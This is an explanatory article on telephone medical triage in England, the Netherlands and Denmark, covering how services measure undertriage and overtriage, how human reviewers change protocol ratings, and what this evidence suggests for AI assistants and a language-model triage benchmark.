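# When an AI assistant should hand off to a human: the evidence from telephone triage

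## How telephone triage works and what a handoff is

Telephone triage means deciding, from a phone call alone, how urgently a person needs medical care and who should provide it. Health services use it to direct people to an ambulance, a doctor, a pharmacist or self-care at home, often at night and at weekends when doctors' surgeries are closed. The person who answers cannot examine the patient, so they rely on the caller's account and, in most services, a protocol. This is a fixed set of questions and rules, usually in software, that leads from symptoms to a decision.

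Much like a telephone triage service, an AI assistant that people ask for advice has only what the user tells it, and it must either deal with the matter itself or pass the person on. A handoff is the transfer of a case from the system that first took it to a human who can do more. Researchers have measured for decades how well telephone services judge which callers need a handoff. AI assistants have not been studied for as long, so the telephone evidence is a sensible place to start.

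### One call, step by step

In England, people with an urgent problem that is not an obvious emergency ring NHS 111. A health advisor, who is a trained call handler without a clinical qualification, answers and works through the call using software called NHS Pathways.

The call opens with administrative questions. The NHS tells callers to expect to be asked who they are, where they are, why they are calling and whether the problem is their own or someone else's. NHS Digital's *How it works* calls the next part Module 0. It consists of questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, with a quick route for callers who report a heart attack, a stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or a blood-sugar problem, because callers who name a well-known emergency are often right. A serious enough answer at this stage triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning.

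Otherwise the advisor moves to Module 1, which starts with a picture of a body. The advisor picks the area, and then the pathway (a branching list of questions) that fits the caller's main or worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question. Questions about dangerous possibilities come first, so in general the longer the questions go on, the less serious the problem is.

In an invented example, a caller's brother has a bad headache and has been vomiting. He is awake and breathing normally, so the advisor finds nothing in Module 0 and chooses the headache pathway. NHS England (2026), which now runs the software, explained in a letter to a coroner that one question in this pathway is whether the patient can carry out normal everyday activities. The brother cannot get out of bed, which brings up a question about a rash that does not fade under pressure, a possible sign of meningococcal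 septicaemia, a fast-moving blood infection. If he has the rash, the result is a Category 2 ambulance, the second-highest priority. If he doesn't, the advisor moves on to less dangerous explanations. The same two questions would have come up if the advisor had started from the vomiting, because more than 100 pathways contain them. The software works by ruling out the worst causes in turn, so nobody in this call has made a diagnosis, and there is no pathway named "meningitis" to choose.

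Triage normally ends in a disposition, which specifies the service the caller needs and how soon. There are many hundreds of dispositions. Examples in NHS Digital's *Key Concepts* include speaking to a primary care service within six hours, contacting a dental service within one hour and receiving a callback from a healthcare professional within four hours. A clinician can also step in before the call reaches a disposition. Only clinicians can use Module 2, which lets them check an advisor's assessment or take over a call that has become too complex. NHS England trains advisors in when to ask for this.

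Because the software sets the questions and their order, the NHS can also offer them without an advisor. NHS 111 online uses the same algorithm as the phone service, and the NHS describes it as covering about 120 topics, one symptom at a time. When a caller has no single main symptom, the phone advisor has a reason to seek clinical advice, whereas the NHS tells online users in that position to pick the symptom that bothers them most. The NHS (2020) sends children under five, people with complex problems from an existing condition and people who need end-of-life care straight to the phone line.

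### Who answers, and how much the protocol decides

Of the three staffing models discussed here, the English one relies most on the protocol. The advisor chooses the pathway, probes vague answers and decides when to call for help, and the software does nearly everything else. *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, a report by England's patient-safety investigator, HSSIB, found that advisors do not usually have access to a caller's medical history. Any service that uses NHS Pathways must have clinical support available at all hours as a condition of its licence. But NHS Pathways handles more than 2.5 million assessments a month by phone, online and face to face, according to NHS England, so clinicians can take only some of them.

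In the Netherlands the person on the phone is a triage nurse, supervised by a general practitioner (GP). Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, describe the software, the Netherlands Triage Standard, which out-of-hours services have used since 2011. The nurse picks one of 56 "entrance complaints" according to the symptom that seems most severe. After five questions on average, the software produces an urgency level:

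| Level | What should happen |
|---|---|
| U1 | Ambulance immediately |
| U2 | Patient seen as soon as possible, within 1 hour |
| U3 | Patient seen within 3 hours |
| U4 | Patient seen within 24 hours |
| U5 | Telephone advice |

The nurse or the supervising GP may then raise or lower the level that the Dutch protocol proposes. This is called an override. It means that a clinically trained person who heard the call can reject the proposed level immediately.

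*The Added Value of Using Video in Out-of-Hours Primary Care Telephone Triage* is set in the Central Denmark Region in 2022, where GPs took every triage contact themselves, by phone or video, with no decision support tool. Most countries instead use nurses with decision support software, according to *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020). Copenhagen's region uses both nurses and physicians. Since 2014, its nurses have had to use the software and can redirect a call to a physician. Physicians from various specialties answer about a third of calls directly and can choose whether to use it.

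Denmark is useful for comparisons because it is a small country with two systems. In recorded calls from late 2016, Graversen and colleagues found that the GPs took just under three minutes on average and the Copenhagen nurses took four minutes and 44 seconds. The software is not the only possible explanation for this difference, because the nurses also had different training and earned an hourly wage, while the GPs earned a fee for each service.

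Whether doctors triage calls in Denmark depends on the region and the hour, and the arrangements have kept changing. In October 2022, Region Zealand replaced its GP-only triage with physicians of any specialty, plus nurses. *Out-of-hours services in Zealand, Denmark* (Blomberg, Haji and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the old service nor the new one had decision support tools, although the nurses now follow predefined clinical instructions. Three regions still have GP cooperatives, but *Danish primary care*, an overview from 2025, reports that since 2024 these have covered only the hours up to 11 pm, after which the ambulance service or a hospital emergency department takes over.

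### Three forms of handoff

A service can hand a case to a clinician, to emergency or face-to-face care, or back to the caller with instructions.

A nurse or doctor can take over a call while the caller is still on the line, or call back later. Callers to NHS 111 cannot request a callback and get one only if their answers during the assessment lead to it. They wait in the same queue as people who used the website, and nurses ring those with the most serious symptoms first. The order depends on what callers said in the first assessment, so a mistake there can put a caller in the wrong place in the queue.

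Handoffs to emergency or face-to-face care vary in how much the service does itself. A health advisor can send an ambulance or arrange a visit to an evening GP. In other cases the service only tells people where to go. For example, 111 online cannot book an appointment with a user's own GP. This matters because an ambulance sets off whatever the caller does next, but a caller told to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, will see a clinician only if they go.

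Safety-netting means telling callers which changes to watch for and what to do if they appear. HSSIB considers it all the more important because advisors work without the medical history. The service closes the case itself with advice, so it is a kept case, but safety-netting also makes it a conditional handoff to the caller, who must notice the change and ring again. Services often do this badly. The doctors who rated the Danish recordings for Graversen and colleagues judged safety-netting poor in 40.5% of the GPs' calls and 34.4% of the nurses' calls where it was relevant. Only one doctor rated each call, so I would not rely on the difference between the groups.

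A missed handoff is a case that should have been passed on but wasn't. If someone triggered a handoff but no human reached the case in time, it is a failed handoff.

A general-purpose chatbot with no clinical service behind it can do only some of this. It can do safety-netting, at whatever length the user will read, and it can tell the user to ring for an ambulance or go to A&E, which is the weaker kind of handoff to care. It can't send an ambulance, bring a nurse onto the line or have one ring back in an hour, so every handoff depends on the person who is ill or worried to act. A company could change that by connecting its chatbot to a clinic, which would make it more like 111 online, where users can be passed to a nurses' queue.

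### Counting right and wrong decisions

A small invented example shows how researchers score triage. Suppose a service takes 1,000 calls, of which 50 are truly urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Rated not urgent | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent calls that the service rated urgent, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent calls that it rated non-urgent, here 760 of 950, also 80%. The 10 urgent calls it rated non-urgent were undertriaged, and the 190 non-urgent calls it rated urgent were overtriaged.

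The positive predictive value is the share of "urgent" ratings that were correct. Here it is 40 of 230, about 17%, so the service is wrong about roughly five in six of the callers it rates urgent. The figure is this low, despite 80% sensitivity and specificity, because urgent calls are rare. The 190 false alarms among the 950 non-urgent callers far outnumber the 40 correct urgent ratings. If 100 of the thousand calls were urgent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would be 31%. The negative predictive value is the share of low ratings that were correct. Here it is 760 of 770, or nearly 99%, even though the service misses one in five urgent cases.

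The same pattern appears in real calls. Spek and colleagues compared Dutch callers who had shortness of breath or chest discomfort in spring 2019 with those in spring 2020, the first spring of the pandemic. Life-threatening conditions made up 13.2% of cases in 2019 and 8.4% in 2020. Sensitivity was 0.68 in both periods and specificity rose from 0.45 to 0.52, but the positive predictive value fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

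Calculating any of these numbers requires a way to establish which calls were truly urgent, called the reference standard. Spek and colleagues used the diagnosis in the GP's records within 30 days of the call, but could get it for only 3,064 of 8,461 callers because many GPs did not cooperate. Graversen and colleagues had doctors listen to the recordings, which works for any call with usable sound but shows only what the doctors thought of the call, not what happened to the patient. The cell with the 10 urgent calls that the service rated too low is the hardest to fill, because if the service told those people to rest at home, it will hear of them again only if they ring back or somebody follows up.

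### AI triage in the NHS App, and chatbots outside it

England's National Health Service plans to offer AI triage to every user of the NHS App by April 2028. NHS England set out this timetable in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026), along with a plan to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Patients can still contact their practice as before.

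Little evidence has been published on NHS England's AI triage tool. In a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, with 23,000 patients, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. According to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, by the GP news outlet Pulse Today, NHS England has not released the number of patients who used the tool or said whether demand simply moved from the phone to the app. A shorter queue also doesn't show whether the right people ended up with self-care advice. When an MP asked about the accuracy of the planned triage, the junior health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025) promised "stringent clinical safety standards" in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament given while the plans were still in development. In a Health Foundation survey that Pulse Today cites, 49% were willing to use the tool.

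Many people already use AI chatbots for medical advice. *AI assisted triage tools*, a report from the British think tank Policy Connect, links this to the strain on the NHS, where the average wait for a non-urgent GP appointment in 2026 is between one and three weeks. Policy Connect hopes that a triage tool inside the NHS will draw some of these people away from unregulated chatbots. Chatbot companies have also moved into health, and researchers have begun to test products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on the decision that a health advisor makes on every call.

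## Undertriage and overtriage, and how often they happen

In the invented example above, a call was either urgent or not. Most services use more levels, so undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than it was, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent. Both terms describe the decision, regardless of what happens next. A service that tells a man with a heart attack to wait until morning has undertriaged him, even if his wife ignores the advice and drives him to hospital. If a caller with a cold develops pneumonia a week later, the service that told her to rest did not necessarily undertriage her.

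Undertriage delays treatment. Overtriage uses up ambulances and appointments, and enough of it makes other patients wait longer, including some who are seriously ill. Overtriage can also expose people to unnecessary tests and treatments, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022).

Undertriage includes more than missed handoffs. A service that sends a GP to a patient who needed an ambulance has undertriaged the case, even though it handed the case off.

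### Ten misses, as 1% and as 20%

The invented service in the previous section took 1,000 calls, 50 of them truly urgent, and rated 10 of those 50 as not urgent. It also raised 190 false alarms. Anyone who wants to report these errors as a rate has to choose what to divide them by:

| Divided by | 10 undertriaged calls | 190 overtriaged calls |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 calls | 1% | 19% |
| Calls where the error was possible (50 urgent, 950 not urgent) | 20% | 20% |
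| Calls that got the rating in question (770 "not urgent", 230 "urgent") | 1.3% | 83% |

All six figures are correct. A manager who wants to know what share of all callers the service puts at risk needs the 1%. The 20% is the chance that the service will miss a real emergency, so it is the relevant figure for a caller who has one.

The undertriage rate over all calls depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. If this service told all 1,000 callers to stay at home, it would miss every urgent case but could still report that 95% of its decisions were safe. If twice as many callers were urgent and its staff performed just as well, undertriage would double to 2% of all calls but stay at 20% of urgent ones.

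Real studies show the same spread. *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), a review for Ireland's Health Research Board, describes a telephone service that had to recognise flare-ups of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The service undertriaged 11% of all calls, which was 20% of the calls about a real flare-up. It overtriaged 17.8% of all calls, which was 29% of the callers it sent to the emergency department and 40% of the callers who had no flare-up. The researchers knew about the undertriaged callers because they had gone to the emergency department despite the advice to stay at home.

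### Doctors who listen to the recordings

These rates also depend on the reference standard. For their Danish comparison, Graversen and colleagues had 24 doctors with experience of telephone triage assess 1,294 recorded calls. Medical students first beeped out anything that would reveal which kind of professional had answered. The doctors then rated each decision on a seven-point scale with the best decision in the middle. The three steps of undertriage are mild (the urgency could have been somewhat higher), moderate (too low, but serious consequences are unlikely) and severe (too low, with a risk of serious consequences). Overtriage also has three steps.

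Graversen and colleagues counted only moderate and severe errors as "clinically relevant" because, in earlier tests, doctors who rated the same call often disagreed on the full scale but agreed well enough on whether an error was at least moderate.

| Share of assessed calls | GPs | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
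| Any undertriage | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Clinically relevant overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Any overtriage | 11% | 23% | 20% |

The nurses undertriaged about half as many calls as the GPs and overtriaged about twice as many. But including the mild errors changes the undertriage rate more than switching from GPs to nurses does. The comparison is also based on few errors, roughly 15 undertriaged calls for the nurses and 30 for the GPs. The 95% confidence interval for the nurses' risk of undertriage is 0.28 to 0.93 times the GPs' risk, so the real difference could be large or slight.

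Some of the nurses' advantage may come from being able to redirect calls to a doctor. The assessors heard only the nurse's part of these calls and could rate redirecting as the best decision.

A doctor who listens to a recording learns only what the call-taker drew out of the caller. If nobody asked about a head injury, the assessor can mark the question as missing but cannot know what the caller would have answered. The assessors rated the essential questioning as poor in 35.9% of the GPs' calls and 27.7% of the nurses'. They also tended to rate their own profession more favourably. All of them were doctors, so the nurses could not benefit from this bias, and when Graversen and colleagues corrected for it, the results moved further in the nurses' favour.

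Random calls contain few dangerous cases, so Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues added 405 riskier calls from the same weeks in *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*. These calls were about abdominal pain in patients aged 30 or over. Such pain can come from a heart attack or a tearing aorta. Clinically relevant undertriage occurred in 7.9% of these calls, compared with 5.5% of the random calls that GPs and nurses had taken. The nurses again undertriaged about half as often as the GPs but overtriaged nearly four times as often.

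The undertriage rate for high-risk calls was 13.2% at night, compared with 6.4% by day and in the evening. Tired staff or stricter gatekeeping when fewer appointments are available could explain this. The rate was 11.3% for patients aged 60 or over and 6.3% for those aged 30 to 59, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither pattern appeared in the random calls. Only 32 of the high-risk calls were undertriaged, so the night-time result needs confirmation before a service changes its shifts in response.

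### Callers who only pretend to be ill

Researchers can avoid the problem of the unasked question by writing the answers in advance. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) trained people to ring 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with invented cases. They presented each of seven cases three times to every centre, making 357 calls in total. GPs had agreed beforehand which questions a call-taker must ask and what the right outcome was. No centre reported spotting a false caller.

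Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed in a single answer. In one pair, a parent rings about a five-year-old boy who has vomited three times. In one version he also fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, but the parent remembers this only when asked about injuries. The right outcome is self-care advice, unless he fell, in which case a doctor should see him the same evening. The other two pairs worked the same way. The added detail was new bruises in an adult with a nosebleed in one pair and irregular use of malaria tablets in an adult with a fever in the other.

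On average, the call-takers asked 21% of the required questions. They chose the right outcome in 58% of calls, undertriaged 41% and overtriaged 1%.

The centres' score of 58% is barely better than the 57% they would have got by giving every caller self-care advice, since four of the seven cases needed only self-care. The call-takers were right in 94% to 100% of calls about those four cases, but in only 22% of the calls about malaria tablets and 2% of the calls about the head injury or the bruises. Of the 153 calls that needed a visit the same evening, 17 led to one. The percentages for each case imply about 13, but on either count the centres undertriaged roughly nine in ten of these calls. In seven of the 17, Derkx and colleagues could find no clinical reason for the advice, so some of the right outcomes may have been luck.

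The 41% figure can't be taken as the rate at which Dutch centres undertriaged real callers, because the researchers chose how many cases needed a visit and hid the one fact that mattered. A real parent might well mention the fall without being asked. For practical reasons, the researchers also left out cases that needed immediate care, which call-takers are known to handle better. The calls were made before 2011, when Dutch services began using the software described in the previous section.

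Even when callers follow a script, a panel decides what counts as the right advice. A GP rang back the caller who had mentioned a malaria drug six times. The panel judged that this caller needed a visit that evening, but in four of the six calls the GP advised self-care. Either those GPs were wrong or the panel was too strict, but the method always counts the disagreement as the GP's mistake. The method also cannot measure how much harm undertriage does, because none of the callers was ill.

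### What happened to the patient afterwards

Later diagnoses and hospital records show what happened to real patients, but the results depend on how long researchers follow them. In one study that Burns and colleagues reviewed, 5.4% of calls rated below the need for an ambulance or an emergency department were followed by a hospital admission within one day, 7.1% within three days and 9.1% within seven. Some of those people needed hospital when they rang. Others fell ill later, or saw a GP on the service's advice and the GP admitted them, in which case the triage worked as intended.

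Hospital records also omit people who needed care but stayed at home and slowly recovered. Some researchers therefore use more than one sign of undertriage. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, an English study, counts both a high urgency rating on arrival at the emergency department and an admission within 24 hours.

Another difficulty is that callers don't always follow the service's advice. Sexton, Dale and colleagues, in *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, cite a study of people who went to an emergency department after a triage call. Hospitals admitted 38% of those the service had directed to immediate or prompt care and 37% of those it had directed to non-urgent care. These similar rates are weak evidence that the triage failed, because the comparison leaves out everyone who stayed at home,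 and people with a low urgency rating who go to hospital anyway are probably sicker, or getting worse faster, than those who don't.

The same problem affects overtriage. If a service advises a caller to go to the emergency department and the caller does not go, the records cannot show whether the service was too cautious or the caller took a risk.

### What the reviews found

The most quoted figures for telephone triage come from Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, who reviewed research published up to March 2010. Their averages depend on who was calling:

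- In ten studies of all kinds of real patients, 4,934 in total, triage was safe in 97% of cases.
- In five studies of highly urgent real patients, 1,266 in total, it was safe in 89%.
- In ten studies with high-risk simulated patients, it was safe in 46%, with results from 9% to 100%.

"Safe" here means not undertriaged. For the real patients, the definition explicitly counts overtriage as safe, so a service that sent everyone an ambulance would have scored 100%.

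Single studies can shift these averages. One found that 70% of 245 highly urgent contacts were unsafe, and leaving it out raises the 89% average to 93%. Another looked only at calls that triage staff had not forwarded to a doctor and found that half of those decisions were unsafe. Huibers and colleagues treated it as an outlier, and leaving it out raises the 97% average to 98%. However, a high average over all calls does not show that the calls staff do not forward are handled safely.

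The gap between 89% and 46% has several possible causes. Researchers write simulated cases to be dangerous and fix the right answer in advance, so they notice every departure from it, whereas several decisions may be defensible in a real call. Reviewers of real calls may also know the outcome, and a case that sounded highly urgent on the phone often looks less urgent afterwards. Huibers and colleagues think studies of real patients are probably more valid because simulated patients cover only a few cases, but they also consider simulated calls more objective than medical record data. Neither figure can serve as the rate at which telephone services miss emergencies.

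When a rate is repeated, it is easy to lose track of which patients it describes. In their discussion, Huibers and colleagues put unsafe contacts with real patients at about 10%, which fits the highly urgent patients, but their figure for all patients is 3%. Nguyen and colleagues cite the 46% for "high-risk groups" without mentioning that the patients were simulated. Their overview, which is not a systematic review and includes authors from digital triage companies, gives 10% to 19% undertriage and 13% to 19% overtriage in primary care. These ranges come from a handful of studies, mainly Dutch and Belgian, that used different methods.

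Systematic reviews have mostly found little data to combine. Sexton and colleagues found 31 studies of telephone triage with software. Four reported hospital admissions that suggested undertriage, but it was not the main focus of any of them. Burns and colleagues screened 10,687 studies and kept 14. They could not combine the results, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

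*Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* (Haimi, 2026) is more positive. It concludes that well-run nurse triage does not increase deaths, hospital admissions or referrals to emergency departments, though it is a single-author narrative review without a formal quality assessment. This conclusion is compatible with the Danish finding that nurses undertriaged 3.7% of calls because, as Huibers and colleagues explain, most conditions do not worsen quickly, and callers who stay worried often ring again or seek care elsewhere. Many of the studies were also too small to detect a difference in deaths, which are rare. An unchanged death rate is therefore weak evidence that a service recognises urgent cases.

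### When "today" counts as safe

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026), a benchmark for language models, shows how much can depend on one detail of the definition. It contains 200 invented cases of fever, based on the statistics of 1,200 real visits to Nigerian health centres. Gabriel and Olawuyi both work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI triage platform in Nigeria. A model reads each case, including vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen level, and chooses between "treat here", "refer today" and "refer now". According to clinical guidelines, 100 of the cases needed "refer now", 60 needed "refer today" and 40 needed "treat here".

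Gabriel and Olawuyi scored the 100 emergencies in two ways. The lenient measure accepts any answer except "treat here", and all three models they tested scored 100% on it. The strict measure accepts only "refer now". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 23% on the strict measure because it answered "refer today" in the other 77 emergencies.

By the definition at the start of this section, the model undertriaged all 77 emergencies. They include meningitis and sepsis, and Gabriel and Olawuyi expect that these patients would be told to come back within 24 hours. None of the 77 is a missed handoff, because the model passed them all on, but a handoff would fail if the patient reached a doctor too late. A system with no missed handoffs among its emergencies can therefore still delay care for most of them.

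The other two models scored 100% on both measures, but so would a program that answered "refer now" every time. Their answers to the less urgent cases, worked out here from the published percentages, are more informative:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer now" cases rated too low, of 100 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| "Refer today" cases rated too low, of 60 | 4 | 21 | 29 |
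| "Refer today" cases rated too high, of 60 | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| "Treat here" cases rated too high, of 40 | 19 | 9 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 70B would have failed to hand off 21 patients who should have gone to hospital that day. Neither measure counts these missed handoffs, because both cover only emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to hand off four such patients but sent most of the others to hospital immediately. The results are weak evidence of how often these errors would happen in practice, because half the test cases are emergencies and callers can rarely give a full set of vital signs by phone.

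The gap between lenient and strict scoring also occurs with real patients. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found four studies of such tools in real use, all of which followed fixed rules. In a Finnish study of 877 assessments, the tool was "safe" in 97.6% and undertriaged 17.2%. Both figures can be true because the researchers accepted advice that was less urgent than a nurse's, as long as it did not downgrade an urgent case to non-urgent care or self-care. They examined the 21 assessments that did downgrade an urgent case this way and found no patient whose safety had suffered, which suggests that their lenient standard was reasonable for those patients.

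A Canadian study in the same review reported 2% undertriage, but it counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated that 91% of triage was safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. They warn against treating this estimate as a summary because each study defined "safe" differently. To make such figures comparable, researchers would have to state the longest delay they count as safe and for which conditions, since waiting until tomorrow may be harmless with a sore throat but fatal with meningitis.

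## What changes when a human reviews the protocol's advice

The usual safeguard against a protocol's mistakes is to have a nurse or doctor check its advice. Handing off from an AI assistant also assumes that a case is safer once a human has it. But a reviewer can also turn a correct rating into a wrong one, and two large studies had opposite results. Dutch nurses and GPs corrected about half of the serious chest-pain cases that their protocol had rated too low. English clinicians who reassessed calls gave low ratings to three times as many very urgent patients as the health advisors who had first assessed the same calls.

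### Chest pain in the Netherlands

Wouters, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort*, studied 2,023 people who rang nine Dutch out-of-hours services with chest pain, pressure or tightness between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 227 had a heart attack or unstable angina (a shortage of blood to the heart that can lead to a heart attack). Another 58 had a different life-threatening condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, bringing the total to 285 serious cases, or 14%.

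Wouters and colleagues compared the software's urgency level with the final one after any override, and counted U1 and U2 (an ambulance, or a doctor within an hour) as urgent. The nurses asked the supervising GP for advice in about half of the calls, so the "human" here is often two people. The counts for the non-serious callers follow from the published percentages:

| | Protocol alone | After overrides |
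|---|---|---|
| Serious cases rated urgent, of 285 | 209 | 244 |
| Other cases rated urgent, of 1,738 | 999 | 1,142 |
| Sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The overrides added 178 urgent ratings, 35 for serious cases and 143 for people who did not need them, or about four unneeded ratings for each serious case gained. That is slightly better than the protocol's own urgent ratings, which included nearly five unneeded ones for each serious case. Whether four is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to send an ambulance unnecessarily. A later section gives a formula for this.

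Rating more people urgent raises sensitivity even if they are chosen at random, so it matters whether the nurses picked the right people. They rated urgent about 223 of the 815 callers whom the protocol had rated non-urgent. These included 37 of the 76 serious cases in that group, compared with about 21 if the nurses had picked at random. They also lowered about 45 urgent ratings, which included two serious cases, compared with about eight in a random choice. So the nurses and GPs were more cautious than the protocol, but they also knew something that the protocol left out.

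Human review affected missed handoffs more than sensitivity. The protocol rated 13 of the 285 serious cases U5, which means telephone advice only. The reviewers raised 12 of these, eight of them to an urgent level, but lowered one other case from U2 to U5, so two serious cases ended up at U5. Most of the 41 serious cases that were still rated too low were at U3, so a doctor should have seen them within three hours. These U3 cases were not missed handoffs, although a delay of that length is dangerous for someone with a heart attack.

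These results have some limitations. In 15% of the calls the nurse had not recorded the override properly, so three GPs who did not know the diagnosis had to work out the final level from what they heard. Wouters and colleagues could not get a diagnosis for another 972 callers, although these resembled the rest in age, sex and symptoms. A low rating was also not always a mistake. Three of the patients with heart trouble had cancer and a short life expectancy, and their GPs chose to keep them out of hospital.

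### Two rounds of triage in England

In England, health advisors pass about half of all NHS 111 calls to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the caller back and assesses the problem again, which is called secondary triage. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, compared the advisors' and clinicians' ratings in 98,946 calls from April 2019 to October 2020. The advisors used NHS Pathways and the clinicians used a different program, Odyssey.

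The clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls, raised it in 12% and left 15% unchanged. Of the calls that an advisor had rated as needing care within an hour, they lowered 92% and moved 17% to self-care. They also raised 9% of the calls rated as needing care within 24 hours to an emergency or to care within two hours. Callers with chest pain or breathlessness were the most likely to have their urgency raised.

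A change of rating does not show who was right. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* linked the same calls to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's assessment. In the table, the sensitivity and specificity at two hours follow from the published counts:

| | Health advisors | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within 2 hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
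| Share of those callers who attended an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
| Sensitivity for attendance, 2-hour level | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity for attendance, 2-hour level | 30% | 87% |
| Sensitivity for attendance, 6-hour level | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for hospital admission, 6-hour level | 94.1% | 81.5% |

High ratings from clinicians were much more likely than the protocol's to be followed by a hospital visit, but clinicians also gave low ratings to more of the people who went to hospital. At the two-hour level, they removed the urgent rating from about eight callers who did not go to the emergency department for each one who did.

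Attendance is a poor sign of need, since emergency departments sent more than two thirds of these visitors home. The urgency that hospital staff assigned on arrival is a better sign. Staff rated 3,003 of the patients as very urgent or in need of immediate resuscitation. The clinicians had rated 493 of these (16.4%) as less urgent than "within 6 hours", and the advisors had done so for 159 (5.3%). The difference was proportionally largest at the lowest level of urgency, where the clinicians had put 202 of the 3,003 patients and the advisors seven. That level includes advice to contact another service as well as self-care, so not all of the 202 were missed handoffs.

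The study concludes that the clinicians' downgrades were generally safe, and it puts potential undertriage at 1.7% of all calls. But the choice of denominator matters here too, because the 493 patients are 0.5% of all calls and about one in six of the patients who arrived at hospital very ill.

### When the advice decides who goes to hospital

The hospital records do not show how many of those 493 ratings were mistakes. As in other studies of this kind, some patients will have got worse after the call or seen a GP first on the clinician's advice. The researchers knew only the urgency level the clinician chose, not what the clinician arranged. Hospital staff also differ in how they rate patients on arrival. About half of the 493 patients were ill enough to be admitted.

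The comparison is also biased in the clinicians' favour, because they spoke to the caller last and their advice influenced who went to hospital. If a clinician told a man with a heart attack to rest at home and he obeyed, the low rating would count as correct. So would a high rating for a healthy woman who went to the emergency department because a clinician sent her. The advisor's rating had less influence because the clinician's advice replaced it. Some of the clinicians' better specificity may therefore reflect callers following advice, and the clinicians' true sensitivity could be lower than 80.4%.

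*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,196 calls in the United States in which a triage nurse asked an emergency physician for a second opinion on a protocol's advice. The physicians agreed with the protocol in 56% of cases, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. Within 72 hours, 32% of callers whose urgency had been lowered went to an emergency department, compared with 73% of those whose urgency had been raised. This difference may have arisen because the physicians recognised who was ill, or because the callers did as they were told.

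By the published counts, about 2.5% of all the callers whose urgency the physicians had lowered were admitted, kept for observation or transferred to another hospital, against nearly 7% of those whose urgency they had raised. This suggests that the physicians sorted the callers by severity to some degree. But Fogelson and colleagues did not look at deaths or at missed and delayed diagnoses, and saw only visits to their own health system's hospitals, so they cannot say whether the downgrades were safe.

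### Better at sorting, but with a higher bar

In the English results, the clinicians were better than the advisors at telling emergency attenders from people who did not attend, so they did more than trade some safety for fewer false alarms. The advisors' "within 1 hour" rating caught about 47% of emergency attenders, and the clinicians' "within 2 hours" rating caught a similar share, 49%. At those levels, the advisors gave a high rating to 35% of the people who did not attend, and the clinicians to only 13%.

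So the clinicians were better at distinguishing urgent calls from non-urgent ones, even if their influence on who attended accounts for part of the gap. They missed more urgent calls because they also required more evidence before rating a call as urgent. A reviewer's skill is separate from their threshold for urgency, so a service that hands cases to skilled clinicians can still miss more urgent calls if their threshold is high enough.

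In the Dutch chest-pain calls, the reviewers also had some skill, since they chose better than chance, but they used a lower threshold for urgency than the protocol did. Their skill and the lower threshold both raised sensitivity.

### Why the reviewers moved in opposite directions

Whether reviewers raised or lowered the urgency depended partly on how urgent the protocol had already rated the calls. The Dutch protocol rated 27% of the serious chest-pain cases as non-urgent, so nurses had many cases to upgrade. The English advisors had told all but 6.5% of the callers who later sought emergency care to be seen within six hours. They had also put 71% of all calls at one or two hours, so most changes could only lower the urgency.

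NHS Pathways produces so many high ratings because a health advisor cannot use clinical judgement to rule out the dangerous causes that its questions leave open. A high rating often means that a dangerous cause has not yet been ruled out, rather than that the problem is probably serious. A clinician who rings back can ask further questions and rule out more of these causes. The physicians in Fogelson and colleagues' study were also checking a deliberately conservative protocol, and they too lowered ratings far more often than they raised them.

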